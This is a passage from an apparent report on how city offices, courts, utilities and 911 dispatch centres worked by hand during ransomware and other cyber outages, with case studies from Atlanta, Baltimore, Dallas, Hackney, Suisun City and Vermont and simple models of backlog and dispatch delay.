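A is how available the item is, T is how much staff trust it to be clean, E is how strong the evidence for that trust is, and S is whether the people responsible for safety have approved its use. Every item has to pass all four tests, and a high average doesn't make up for failing one.

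Suppose a city office needs a login, the permit database, zoning maps, a payment system and an inspector's approval to issue a building permit. If everything except the maps is back, the city has restored 80% of the components but may still be unable to issue any permit that depends on zoning. Dallas had a similar problem when its main permit system came back weeks before its maps.

Chiu's condition also affects which backup a city chooses. An older copy that investigators have verified may be enough to run a limited service, even if a newer one exists. A city could restore last month's permit records, accept new applications on paper and add the missing weeks' records later.

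Chiu drew the framework from 797 papers, guidance documents and incident reports, but it is still untested. Its thresholds have no agreed values, and its worked examples are invented. It is most useful as a reminder to choose a service and list everything that service needs, because a city that restores systems one by one may not discover a missing dependency until the end.

### Why Saint Paul took longer

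Nevada's 28 days and Saint Paul's 75% measure different things. Nevada declared recovery when its services were running, although some data was still missing. Saint Paul reported the share of systems it had restored by 22 October, but press coverage of the figure doesn't explain what the city counted as a system.

Saint Paul's figure of 75% may never reach 100%. In Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025), the deputy chief information officer, Mary Gleich-Matthews, said that many old applications "couldn't come back". The city moved up the launch of a new permit and licensing platform to September, which let residents apply for permits again even though the old software was permanently lost. If the city's list still included such programs, 75% understates how much of its normal service had returned.

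The definitions don't account for the whole gap, though, because individual services also took longer in Saint Paul. These outages run from the day of encryption in Nevada and from the network shutdown in Saint Paul:

| Service | Approximate outage |
|---|---|
| Nevada: firearm background checks | 21 days |
| Nevada: employment background checks | 22 days |
| Saint Paul: online water payments | Up to 44 days |
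| Saint Paul: permits, on the new platform | 51 days |
| Saint Paul: public internet in libraries | 52 days |

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some online services return in St. Paul after cyberattack* (2025) gives the date for water payments, and FOX 9's *Most St. Paul services restored following ransomware attack* gives the planned launch date for the permit platform. All five services probably made the news because they were slow to return, so the table compares the slower services in each recovery and is little help in estimating the average recovery time.

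The extent of the shutdown is probably the main reason for the difference. Nevada isolated a group of affected machines and had its network back in two days. Saint Paul turned off everything and then required checks on nearly every employee and device, so its workload depended more on the size of the city government than on the damage. For example, the attack never compromised the library internet, according to the City of Saint Paul (2025), but the city kept it off until 18 September in case it offered a path into internal systems.

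Staffing may also have mattered. Nevada had contracts with specialist firms before the attack, and they started work within hours. Saint Paul hired its response firm within a day of detecting the intruder, and 34 National Guard members helped for 17 days. But the city's chief information officer, Jaime Wascalus, told a conference that it didn't have enough people of its own. FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack* reported that Minnesota later granted $1.2 million in disaster aid because the attack had "exceeded the city's response capacity".

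It's also possible that Saint Paul was more careful. A slower recovery would be worthwhile if it prevented a second attack, but neither government has published evidence of how much risk its checks removed.

Intact backups could shorten only one part of Saint Paul's recovery, and by September that part doesn't seem to have been causing the delay. Almost two months after the attack, city spokesperson Jennifer Lor said that departments still had to test some of the systems that were down, and that others depended on systems that weren't ready (Church, 2025, *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response*).

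## Running city offices by hand

Saint Paul took 51 days to reopen permit applications. In an outage that long, an office has to work by hand or turn people away. When ransomware hit Atlanta on 22 March 2018, some offices carried on with pen and paper and others stopped, depending mostly on whether staff could do the job without looking up a record.

### Atlanta's first days on paper

The attack affected 147 of Atlanta's 424 applications (35%), including 49 critical ones. Interim chief information officer Daphne Rackley gave these figures in a budget presentation, which Government Technology covered in *Total costs still unknown Atlanta moves to refortify post hack*. Her slides listed 95 mission-critical applications, so the attack probably hit about half of them. Staff waited five days for permission to turn their systems back on, according to TechTarget's *Atlanta ransomware attack cost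 city more than $5 million*.

The day after the attack, the City of Atlanta (2018) published a list of what each department could still do. Planning staff were taking permit applications and fees and inspecting buildings, though assigning inspectors took longer. Parks staff reviewed event applications by hand, jail staff processed inmates on paper, and rubbish collection ran on schedule. Operators on the 311 line, which handles non-emergency requests, took pothole reports by phone and called the water department's dispatchers about water emergencies.

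Jobs that needed existing records went worse. The municipal court couldn't check its warrants, and 311 operators couldn't answer questions about water bills. Procurement staff could process contracts but couldn't issue purchase orders until they regained access to the city's Oracle software.

The city's list was probably too optimistic. It described the police as unaffected, but officers had to write incident reports by hand, and the department lost access to archived dashcam video from almost all its cars. In June a police spokesman still hoped that vendors could restore the system. The police chief argued that body-camera footage had survived and that dashcam video doesn't decide a case. Jessica Gabel Cino, a law professor at Georgia State University, told reporters that it often does, according to KSL's *Atlanta police*. The police said they knew of no pending case that the loss had affected,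 but working by hand cannot replace any recordings that are permanently lost.

### Courts that heard only urgent cases

Atlanta Municipal Court normally handled more than 250,000 cases a year, or about 4,800 a week. The day after the attack, it still heard cases of people in custody, using handwritten tickets. It rescheduled everyone else's hearings and promised not to penalise them for missing the original date.

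Three weeks later the building was open but the court was still not in session, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At one Atlanta court, thousands still feeling the sting of cyberattack* reported. Government Technology reported that the court had to process nearly 20,000 cases by hand, which is about four weeks of its normal load. The court held no ordinary sessions for at least three weeks, so much of this work must have been setting new dates.

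The promise not to penalise people did little for anyone who had missed a hearing before the attack. David Evans needed to settle a traffic ticket and a missed court date before starting work as a firefighter recruit, but the court had suspended its usual walk-in session for such cases. He went to the court every day for two weeks and then gave up. A defence lawyer told the newspaper that people in this position would normally risk arrest or the loss of their driving licence.

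Cleveland's municipal court made a similar choice in 2025. From 23 February to 12 March it did little except arraign people in jail, reading them the charges and taking their pleas. The Qilin ransomware gang later claimed the attack, but the court had not verified this when Comparitech's *Ransomware gang says it hacked Cleveland Municipal Court* (2025) appeared.

The postponements lasted much longer than the closure. The court had to reschedule dozens of trials. It also moved every criminal and civil hearing scheduled from 24 February to 11 March to a date at least 30 days after it reopened, according to its statement in News 5 Cleveland's *Cleveland Municipal Court reopens after cyber attack* (2025). The 17-day closure therefore delayed a hearing due on 24 February until at least 11 April, 46 days later. The public could not return until 12 days after Ohio's cyber-response team finished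 its work on 28 February, as News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio Cyber-Response Force says 'mission ended' at Cleveland Municipal Court last week* reported.

Sending residents to another office is often the simplest fallback, but the city has to tell them about it. News 5 Cleveland's *Cleveland Municipal Court is still not back to normal after cyber attack* reports that Jeff Heisler lost a week's pay waiting for the court to complete a background check for a new job. He then learned that the county sheriff's office could do it for $10, and got it there in under five minutes. The article also reports that court staff were still doing some tasks by hand, without internet access, after the court reopened. When Middletown, Ohio, lost its fingerprint checks later that year, residents could likewise turn to county sheriffs.

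### How Baltimore reopened property sales

Ransomware called RobbinHood took down Baltimore's office systems on 7 May 2019. A separate attack in 2018 had taken down the city's emergency dispatch software. Bisson (2019), citing NPR, noted that two weeks after the 2019 attack, employees still couldn't use their city computers or email and were working on personal laptops, through personal email accounts or on paper. This got some work done, but city business was accumulating on machines the city didn't control.

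Property sales stopped altogether because staff couldn't see the billing data they needed to issue accurate lien certificates. A lien certificate lists any unpaid taxes, water charges or other debts attached to a property, and the city issues one before it will record a deed. Buyers need the certificate because any debts left unpaid pass to the new owner.

The city's solution, from 20 May, was to issue certificates without knowing the debts. According to the City of Baltimore's *Process of Recording Deeds in the Baltimore City Land Records* (2019), the seller signed an affidavit promising to pay any outstanding charges within ten days of being invoiced. The city then issued a handwritten or typed certificate showing no liens. Under the city code, this certificate stopped the city from ever claiming older debts against the property, although it could still pursue the seller. This protected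 the buyer and the title insurer, and left the city with the risk that a seller would disappear without paying. The city kept the right to delay a sale if that risk looked unreasonable.

The office opened from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. that week, and its output rose quickly. The daily counts come from the City of Baltimore's *City Processes Hundreds of Real Property Transactions During First Week* (2019), which gives the normal volume as 150 to 175 transactions a day. The shares are based on the midpoint of that range.

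| Date in 2019 | Applications processed | Share of a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20 May | 42 | 26% |
| Tuesday 21 May | 90 | 55% |
| Wednesday 22 May | 142 | 87% |
| Thursday 23 May | 188 | 116% |

Over the four days, the office handled 71% of its normal volume. Few offices publish daily counts of manual work, so this is unusually good evidence of how much a paper process can handle. Longer hours helped, as did postponing the slowest part of the job, finding out what the seller owed, until the systems returned.

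### Working through the backlog

Suppose an office handles a share f of its normal volume by hand for D days. Each day it falls behind by 1 − f of a day's work, which adds up to D(1 − f) days' work. If it later works at 1 + g times its normal rate, new work takes up the 1 and leaves g for the backlog. Clearing the backlog then takes

T = D(1 − f)/g days.

An office that handles half its normal volume for 20 working days and then works 10% faster than normal needs 20 × 0.5/0.1 = 100 working days to clear the backlog. If overtime lets it work 50% faster, it needs 20. Recovery time depends as much on the speed of the catch-up as on the quality of the fallback, and the catch-up relies on staff who may already be tired.

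Baltimore's deed backlog is a useful test of the formula. Sales stopped for about nine working days, in which the office would normally have processed about 1,460 applications, and it fell about 190 further behind in the first four days of manual work. At Thursday's pace, clearing these 1,650 applications would have taken about 65 working days. But on 10 June, after only about ten more working days, the city announced that the backlog was gone. To process everything by then, the office would have had to work at twice its normal rate, although it had planned to return to its usual hours. More likely, buyers and sellers had postponed many sales and never applied, or the city counted only the applications it had received. The formula overestimates the time needed to clear a backlog when people delay or abandon their requests.

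The formula can also give too short a time, because staff often have to redo work they did on paper. After a cyberattack on 12 October 2023, courts in 104 Kansas counties accepted paper filings until early January. If they accepted every filing, f was 1 and the formula predicts no backlog. But clerks needed until about May to enter the new cases and documents, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*. Some offices shortened their opening hours to make time for this, and a team of about a dozen clerks helped courts in other districts.

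If entering a paper record later takes a share r of the time that the original job would have taken, the formula becomes

T = D(1 − f + rf)/g.

The Kansas courts took about 1.4 times as long to catch up as they had spent working on paper. With f = 1, that ratio would fit clerks who worked 20% faster than normal and needed 28% of the usual time to enter each filing. Other combinations fit equally well, and the courts didn't publish either number.

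### Five months without a water bill

Taking a payment by hand is easier than working out what somebody owes. Atlanta's water customers could pay by cheque at City Hall, by post, or at Western Union and Walmart, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Update city still working to restore computer systems following cyberattack* (2018). The city had fallen behind on reading meters and waived late fees. Baltimore couldn't produce new bills, but customers could phone for the amount of their last one and pay it in person or by post.

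Middletown, Ohio, had what the city called a cyber incident on about 17 August 2025. Breached.Company's *Five months of financial chaos, $1M+ in recovery costs* (2026) describes an attack that encrypted the city's systems and left 24,000 customers without bills for five months, until 16 January. By early October, according to Journal-News' *Middletown cyberattack*, the municipal court was on its normal schedule, court staff were searching records for people who came in, and the health department was issuing birth and death certificates. The income tax office could accept payments but couldn't look up accounts, and the water office couldn't open new accounts.

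Middletown's meters and their radio transmitters kept working throughout. When billing resumed, staff subtracted the last reading before the attack from the newest one to get each customer's total use. Billing is an unusual case for the backlog formula because a single calculation per customer replaced five months of missed ones.

Customers ended up with the backlog instead. Journal-News' *Sticker shock* (2026) describes a resident who had never paid more than $95 a month and received a bill for $578.20, or about $115 for each missed month. The city defended its readings as accurate, and they may well have been, but a customer with only a five-month total can't easily check for a leak or a mistake. City of Middletown's *Important Notice* (2026) gave customers until 31 August 2026 to pay. The city had switched off automatic payments, and it warned that anyone who turned them back on would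 pay the whole sum at once. The Journal-News (2026) reported that the water office hired two temporary workers in March 2026, two months after billing returned, because so many people were calling.

The city had considered estimating bills sooner. In November it announced that December's bills would use each customer's consumption from a year earlier plus 25%, so that customers would owe less later. It dropped the extra charge after residents protested, according to Journal-News' *Middletown backs down from 25% charge on water bills* (2025). The estimated bills apparently never went out; the newspaper later reported that customers got their first bills in January and February. Estimated bills would have spread out customers' payments and kept some money coming in, but residents would have had to trust a city that had told them very little about the attack.

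The delay also strained the city's finances. Middletown expected about $14.6 million from water payments in 2026, not counting a planned rate rise, so five months of bills were worth roughly $6 million. In December the council advanced $1 million to its solid waste, transit and storm water funds, which also depended on the missing payments. It then postponed the 15% rate rise by six months so that customers could catch up, according to Journal-News' *Middletown delays planned 15% water rate increase due to utility billing outage* (2026). The city expects the increase to bring in about $1.2 million in the second half of 2026, so postponing it probably cost a similar amount.

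### Benefit claims in Hackney

A late benefit payment can do more harm than a late water bill because it may leave a household short of rent. The London Borough of Hackney helps people on low incomes by paying housing benefit towards their rent and reducing their council tax, a local property tax. Ransomware hit the council on 11 October 2020. According to *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the attackers encrypted the council's data and deleted 10% of its backup before staff stopped them. Some services did not return to normal until 2022. Computer Weekly reported that tenants couldn't pay rent, report repairs or apply for housing benefit.

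A benefit claimant whom the ombudsman calls Miss B sent Hackney council proof on 9 October 2020 that her son had been awarded a disability allowance, which entitled her to more benefit. The council had already cut her benefit because her income had risen, and the ransomware attack two days later left it unable to correct the amount. In February 2021 it advised her to keep paying her usual council tax, although that sum was too high. It paid her part of the missing benefit in August 2021 but still owed her about £1,100 that October, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021).

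Mr B, who was self-employed, supplied the last documents for his claim in September 2020. The council reassessed his housing benefit a year later and his council tax in February 2022. In *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* (2022), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman accepted that the council had no working systems until the end of May 2021 and then had to work through a backlog. The ombudsman found a service failure in both cases, though it considered the attack largely outside the council's control. The council agreed to pay Miss B £250 and Mr B £200.

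These dates roughly fit the formula. If the benefits office processed no changes for the 33 weeks between the attack and the end of May, and then worked at twice its normal rate, it would have caught up in mid-January 2022. Mr B's case took slightly longer. But the office could not process many types of claim even after its systems came back, so limited software may have held it up as much as staff shortages.

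Miss B's case also suggests that the council kept paying benefits at their old rates. That would have worked fairly well for claimants whose circumstances hadn't changed, but it would have hurt people who had just lost income or gained a new entitlement, and benefit systems exist largely to respond to such changes.

### When each service returned

Atlanta and Baltimore published enough dates to compare the return of individual services. The day counts start from the attack.

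| City and service | Status | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta: staff computers | Permission to restart after about five days | 5 |
| Atlanta: online business licences | Out until at least 30 March 2018 | 8 or later |
| Atlanta: airport wireless network | Back on 2 April | 11 |
| Atlanta: online water payments | Back on 8 May | 47 |
| Atlanta: online court payments and hearing lists | Back by 11 June | 81 |
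| Baltimore: property sales | By hand from 20 May 2019, backlog cleared by 10 June | 13 and 34 |
| Baltimore: auctions of towed cars | Resumed on 10 June | 34 |
| Baltimore: older parking tickets | Payable again by 10 June | 34 |
| Baltimore: online permit applications | Working by 10 June, with payment by cheque or money order | 34 |
| Baltimore: staff computers and email | 35% of staff on 4 June, 65% on 10 June | 28 and 34 |
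| Baltimore: new water bills | Still unavailable on 10 June | After 34 |

The date for Atlanta's water payments comes from Godwin's *You can pay your Atlanta water bill online again* (2018). Most of the Baltimore entries come from the City of Baltimore's *City Provides Update on Baltimore Ransomware Attack* (2019), and the figure for 4 June comes from Baltimore Fishbowl. Baltimore's deeds office is more impressive because it exceeded its normal volume while most city employees still couldn't log in. Two days after the city's update, CBS News' *Baltimore Ransomware Attack* reported that residents would feel the effects for months.

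### Why the cost estimates differ

Published figures for what the ransomware attack cost Atlanta range from $2.6 million to $17 million because they cover different periods and kinds of spending. The lowest figure covers emergency contracts from the first two weeks. Route Fifty's *So far, Atlanta's ransomware costs top $2.6 million* describes this money as paid, but Packet Storm's *Atlanta projected to spend at least $2.6 million on ransomware recovery* describes it as budgeted, so the city may not have spent all of it. One $730,000 contract covered Microsoft cloud services, the Active Directory identity system and Windows support. Seven more contracts soon took the total past $5 million.

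The $17 million was an upper estimate. *What Cities Can Learn From Atlanta's Cyberattack* (Sneed, 2019) traces it to a city report obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The Atlanta Fed's *Ransomware hopefully not coming soon to a computer near you* (2019) breaks it down into at least $6 million already spent on investigation and repair and up to $11 million set aside for upgrades and future defence. ITIF's statement that Atlanta spent around $17 million on recovery therefore seems too high. Fifteen months after the attack, Mayor Bottoms told Congress that recovery had cost about $7.2 million so far, some of which insurers had reimbursed, and that she expected the total to rise (*Cybersecurity Challenges for State and Local Governments*, 2019).

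Whether upgrades belong in the total depends on what the city would have bought anyway. Middletown voted to spend $1,029,410 after its attack, but this included $295,610 for equipment and consulting it had already planned for 2026 and $404,400 for two more years of security monitoring. The remaining $329,400, less than a third of the total, is a better estimate of the cost of the immediate response.

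Baltimore's estimate of about $18 million was also early. City officials were already using it four weeks after the attack, when most staff were still locked out, according to StateScoop's *Baltimore anticipates 90 percent recovery from ransomware by week's end*. *Update on Baltimore's ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2019) noted that the city agreed that August to move $6 million from a fund for parks and public facilities to help pay for repairs and stronger security. None of these totals appears to include residents' losses, such as the pay people gave up to attend a closed court.

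Neither Atlanta nor Baltimore could count on recovering its money from the attackers. In November 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Iranians over the Atlanta attack. In May 2025, six years after the attack on Baltimore, another Iranian, Sina Gholinejad, pleaded guilty in a federal court in North Carolina to taking part in the RobbinHood attacks.

### Which jobs staff could do by hand

| Job | How well it worked by hand | Main difficulty |
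|---|---|---|
| Property sales | Above normal volume within four days | Unknown debts to collect later |
| Permits and inspections | Continued, more slowly | Assigning inspectors, taking payments |
| Urgent court hearings | Continued | Checking warrants |
| Other court hearings | Mostly stopped | Access to case records |
| Payments on existing bills | Continued at counters and by post | Finding the amount due |
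| New water bills | Stopped | Access to readings and accounts |
| Changes to benefits | Mostly stopped | Access to claims and the rules for calculating them |

There is less evidence about payroll. Vumetric's *Atlanta Ransomware Attack Freezes City Business* (2018) reports that Atlanta expected to pay its employees on time. Nevada protected its payroll run. Payroll should tolerate an outage fairly well, because most employees earn about the same each month. An employer can repeat the last payment and correct it later if it has kept a copy of the payment file and can reach its bank.

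Manual work went best where residents could bring the necessary information with them, as permit applicants do with their plans, or where staff could act first and correct mistakes afterwards, as when a seller promises to pay a debt that nobody can yet look up. It worked less well for tasks that depend on existing records. A judge can't safely decide a case without the file, and a clerk can't calculate a new benefit without the old claim.

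The missing records only partly explain which services stopped. Baltimore couldn't see its lien data either, but its deeds office reopened because the city agreed to bear the cost of errors. Miss B had already sent Hackney proof of her son's award, so the council could perhaps have paid her a provisional amount and recovered any overpayment later. Doing this for thousands of claimants would have risked mistakes and some fraud, and benefit law may have limited what the council could do. Without such an arrangement, Miss B had to cover the shortfall herself for most of a year.

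## Emergency dispatch without computers

A council can correct a benefit payment months later, but someone reporting a house fire needs help within minutes. A dispatch centre that loses its computers therefore has to start working by hand almost at once.

### From the call to the crew's arrival

A 911 call goes to a call-taker, usually along with the caller's number and approximate location. The call-taker finds out where the emergency is and what has happened. A dispatcher then chooses a crew, sends it and tracks it. The call-taker also tells the caller what to do until help arrives. In a small centre, one person may do both jobs. In Vermont, six centres answer all the state's 911 calls and transfer some to one of 37 dispatch centres, according to the Public Safety Communications Task Force's *Community Listening Session No. 1* (2024).

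CAD, the dispatch software, links these steps. It also sends information to mobile terminals (the computers in police cars and fire engines) and to station alerting equipment, which sounds an alarm in the fire station and announces the call.

| Step | With computers | By hand | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the caller | The phone system supplies a number and location | The call-taker asks | Callers who can't speak or don't know where they are |
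| Recording the call | CAD checks the address and shows earlier calls there | The call-taker fills in a card | Warnings about weapons, hazards or illness |
| Choosing a crew | CAD recommends one by position and availability | The dispatcher checks a board and asks over the radio | Certainty about who is closest |
| Sending the crew | Terminals and station alerting show the details | The dispatcher reads them out | Speed and accuracy |
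| Checking a person or car | The officer searches from the car | The officer asks a dispatcher | Warrants and licence records, if the dispatcher's link is also down |
| Logging progress | The crew presses a button and CAD stores the time | The crew reports by voice and someone writes it down | Reliable times |

The phone network that delivers 911 calls is usually separate from the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, so a city can truthfully announce that 911 is working while its dispatchers are writing addresses on paper.

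Dispatch centres can also lose one function and keep the rest. In August 2025, a statewide fault in California, which was not an attack, stopped dispatchers in one county from seeing callers' numbers and locations, so callers had to give them aloud (Paso Robles Press, *911 service restored in San Luis Obispo County*, 2025). A year later, dispatchers in New Hampshire temporarily couldn't look up driving records, criminal records or active warrants, according to DysruptionHub's *Merrimack County, New Hampshire, cybersecurity incident disrupts police records access*. Officers there could still make traffic stops but might not have learned that a driver was wanted.

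### Cards, radios and neighbours

When computer-aided dispatch (CAD) fails, the call-taker typically writes the address, phone number, problem and time on a card. Someone carries the card to the dispatcher or reads it out over the phone. The dispatcher picks a crew, radios the details and moves the card to the part of a board that shows which crews are busy. Crews report by voice when they set off, arrive and finish.

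When ransomware disabled Baltimore's computer-aided dispatch system for about 17 hours in March 2018, call-takers phoned details to dispatchers instead of sending them electronically. City officials said a technician working on another problem had accidentally left a gap in a firewall. The outage lasted only two or three shifts, so it is weak evidence about longer ones. Dispatchers in Hayward, California, used pen and paper for about two weeks in July 2023, until technicians restored the city's internal network, which the city announced in *Hayward municipal computer network restored following disruptive cybersecurity event* (2023).

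Manual dispatch gets disproportionately slower as a centre gets busier, because only one person can talk on a radio channel at a time. Suppose a single dispatcher spends an average of h minutes on each call, and λ calls arrive per minute at random. In the standard queueing model, a call waits an average of

W = λh²/(1 − λh) minutes

before the dispatcher can start on it. Fairfield, the city next to Suisun City, provides realistic starting values. Its dispatch centre took an average of 61 seconds to send a crew after receiving a 911 call, according to a grand jury report from the Solano County Superior Court (2023), and its total of 282,195 calls over six years comes to about five an hour. If paper doubled the handling time from one minute to two, the average time from call to dispatch, including the wait, would rise from 65 seconds to 144. At 20 calls an hour, it would rise from 90 seconds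 to six minutes.

The doubling is only an assumption, and real centres, unlike the model, have several dispatchers and take the most urgent calls first. But the model could help explain why losing CAD might barely affect a small town when it would cause serious delays in a large city on a busy night.

A centre can also send its calls to a neighbouring agency. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the CAD system in Oakland, California, froze and the dispatch centre also lost its phone lines and internet connection. Paper cards wouldn't have been enough without phones. Russell and Kirkwood (2026) reported in *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down* that the county sheriff's office took the emergency calls and that CAD was back the next evening, but the phones were not. Their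 article did not attribute the outage to an attack.

Neighbouring agencies can also help with individual tasks. When ransomware hit Graham, Texas, officers who could no longer run checks from their cars asked dispatchers at a nearby sheriff's office to run them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack*.

### How Dallas dispatched by radio

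Dallas had to work by hand on a much larger scale after the attack of 3 May 2023. The fire department had switched to manual dispatch by early that morning, its spokesman said in an Associated Press story (Insurance Journal, 2023). Two days later, police and firefighters were still getting calls by radio and writing addresses on paper, NBC5 (2023) reported. The City of Dallas (2023) said its 911 operators had practised these procedures before the attack.

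Call-takers now had to write down each address by hand, dispatchers read it aloud, and crews made their own notes. Any of these steps could introduce a mistake that CAD would have prevented by sending everyone the same text. The Record reported that police and ambulances went to the wrong location several times over a period of days. Misheard or miscopied addresses probably caused at least some of these errors.

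Dallas had to use automatic and radio dispatch at the same time for part of the recovery, because the police got automatic dispatch back before many fire crews did. According to the City of Dallas, call-takers were entering calls into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system again by 9 May, but dispatchers had to know which fire crews would receive a call on screen and which needed to hear it by radio.

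### Suisun City moves its dispatchers

The attack on Suisun City began at about 5:45 a.m. on Friday 7 August 2026. It affected 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and police records. The city's network was set to shut down automatically when it detected an intruder, a city spokesman said in KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack*. An automatic shutdown is useful before dawn, when there may be no technician at work to decide, but if dispatch runs on the same network, the shutdown disables it too, without anyone considering the consequences.

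Suisun City moved its own dispatchers to the Solano County sheriff's centre in Fairfield, where they answered the city's 911 calls, according to KTVU's *Suisun City cyberattack forces closure of City Hall, 911 re-routing*. This was probably better than leaving the calls to county staff, because the dispatchers already knew the city's streets and crews and the county didn't have to find extra people. The dispatchers presumably had working computers there, though the city hasn't said which of the county's systems they could use.

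The dates below come mainly from Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | The network shuts down and dispatchers start working through the county centre |
| 8 August | 1 | The city council declares a state of emergency |
| 18 August | 11 | The water counter reopens for cash and cheques, while other City Hall counters stay closed |
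| 8 September | 32 | Residents can pay water bills by card online, but not at the counter |
| 22 September | 46 | All City Hall departments are open to the public, and dispatchers are still working through the county centre |

The emergency declaration gave the city faster access to outside support and a way to recover some of its costs. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, California's Office of Emergency Services, outside technicians and the city's insurer helped with the response. The city never called the software ransomware in its public updates, but the mayor told KTVU that a negotiation team would handle any ransom question. Infosecurity Magazine cited a report that the council was to meet on 11 August about the attackers' demands.

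Residents could keep using the city's permit portal and its system for public records requests because the city hosted both outside its own network. The city postponed water disconnections for unpaid bills twice, from 26 August to 23 September.

*Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack* (Jones, 2026) described the reopening of City Hall as a return to regular operations. That description fits the public counters but not dispatch, which still depended on another government's building after 46 days. The mayor expected full network recovery to take several months, according to CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident*, and the city was still recovering in late November.

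### Vermont loses one product everywhere

Suisun City could use its neighbour's centre because the attack had not affected it. Vermont had less choice in November 2026, when nearly all of its police agencies lost the same product, Valcour, which combines CAD with police records and lets agencies share case reports. Many fire and ambulance services used it too.

The supplier, CrossWind Technologies, warned the state of a potential security threat late on Monday 16 November. Sources differ on whether officials took Valcour offline that night (Flavin, 2026, *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline*) or the next morning (Solsaa, 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*). Officials also isolated the state systems connected to it. DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) noted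 that officials had not said whether an intruder got in or whether ransomware was involved. The threat was still under investigation in early December, so the outage can only be called a possible cyber incident.

Dispatchers in Windham County switched to paper, radio and phone, and other agencies went back to older systems. Police could still search state criminal histories and national crime databases, which many agencies would miss more than computer-aided dispatch. But they lost the local history in Valcour, such as earlier calls to an address. Jeremy Evans, the police chief in Brattleboro, told Solsaa that the outage didn't slow his officers' responses but hindered their "knowledge base of the call". He thought this could make calls more dangerous for officers.

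A neighbouring agency could have answered Brattleboro's calls, but it couldn't have supplied the missing history, because it had lost Valcour too. Sharing a product among agencies is convenient, but it also makes the loss of that product harder to work around.

Valcour was still down after more than two weeks. The state was considering returning to the system that Valcour replaced. It hoped to have a temporary replacement by the end of the year and train staff on it in January. Even on that schedule, many agencies would go at least six weeks without their normal software.

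### Did anyone wait longer for help?

No one seems to have published before-and-after response times for any of these outages, or a count of people harmed. Officials often said that 911 was unaffected. In Vermont this was probably true of the six centres that answer 911 calls, but most of the disruption was in the dispatch centres and patrol cars.

Accounts from Dallas conflict on whether emergency responses slowed. A police spokesperson said that staff were trained for such situations and that response times had not changed, according to Police Magazine. Leaders of the police and firefighters' associations said that responses had slowed, and the firefighters' leader, Jim McDade, said that crews were missing calls because of problems with the dispatch system, Government Technology reported. Both sides had reasons to favor their own version, since the city would want to reassure residents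 and the associations would want to stress their members' difficulties. But McDade described a specific failure, and the reports of crews going to wrong addresses make some delay hard to doubt.

The two sides may also have been timing different things. Response times counted from when a crew receives its orders, rather than from when the phone rings, leave out any delay the caller faces while the dispatch centre handles the call, which is where manual work is slowest.

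CAD normally records these times, so losing it removes a city's main way of measuring the outage's effect. The attack apparently left Dallas unable to log police response times on its public dashboard, according to The Dallas Express. Researchers could perhaps reconstruct them from phone records, radio recordings and paper cards. They would still need to separate the effect of the attack from the staff shortage and rising demand that were already causing long waits. Deaths would be even harder to attribute to the attack, because a city may have too few life-threatening calls in eight days for a small increase in deaths to stand out.

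Until someone does this work, it's reasonable to believe that manual dispatch gets crews to most emergencies, but not to claim that it does so as quickly or as safely as CAD.

### Why the fallback works better than most

Like permit applicants, 911 callers supply most of the essential information themselves. A crew can put out a fire without knowing who called from that address last year. Each emergency also ends fairly soon, so unfinished work doesn't pile up for months as it did in Hackney, although someone still has to type up the cards. A centre with Fairfield's average of 129 emergency calls a day would have about 1,000 cards to enter after eight days.

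Dispatchers also have better fallbacks. Radios and phones can keep working without the office network, and a neighbouring centre does nearly the same job. Dispatch staff may also get more practice with outages than most office workers, since ordinary faults and maintenance can take CAD down.

Cities usually restore dispatch first, as Dallas did, because a delay can kill someone. After a ransomware attack in March 2026, Foster City, California, had 911 and police services back within hours, while KQED reported that many other services were down for more than a week.

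Giving emergency dispatch priority doesn't guarantee that a city's own dispatch software returns first. Hayward's computer-aided dispatch system came back along with the wider network, and Suisun City reopened every City Hall counter while its dispatchers were still in Fairfield. The rebuild may simply have been difficult, but a fallback that can last for weeks also makes it safer for a city to restore the original system slowly.

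## Water and power plants under manual control

Emergency dispatchers can work on paper for weeks because callers keep telling them what has happened, but water operators get most of their information from sensors. If they lose the computers that collect the readings, someone has to go to each site and read the gauges.

### From the sensor to the hand switch

*A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (Hassanzadeh, Rasekh and colleagues, 2020) describes the layers of a typical supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Sensors measure tank levels and pressures, and logic controllers use the readings to switch pumps and valves. The controllers send data to a central server by cable, radio, phone network or internet. Operators follow the readings on a screen, where they can also start a pump or change a setting.

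Electricity networks have similar layers, but their controllers operate circuit breakers, large switches that connect or disconnect a line. Many breakers are in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage.

The layers can fail separately. A controller that loses contact with the central server can often keep following its program, but nobody in the control room can monitor it. Operators have to bypass a controller that fails or that they no longer trust. Many pumps have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto" for this purpose. The controller starts and stops the pump when the switch is on "auto", while turning it to "hand" starts the motor directly. Workers can also turn many valves with a wheel and operate many breakers at the substation.

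A hand switch may also bypass protections in the controller's program, such as a rule that stops a pump before it runs dry, so someone has to stay and watch. Some newer equipment has no true bypass, because its "hand" button is on a screen and the command still passes through the controller.

Cities rarely say what they mean by "manual operation," which can range from reading extra gauges while the controllers work as usual to starting every pump by hand.

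### Water plants that switched to manual

| Place and date of attack | Effect on supply | Time under manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Riviera Beach, Florida, 29 May 2019 | None reported | Pump and testing systems only partly back two weeks after the city disclosed the attack |
| Arkansas City, Kansas, 22 September 2024 | None reported | No end date in the city's first statements |
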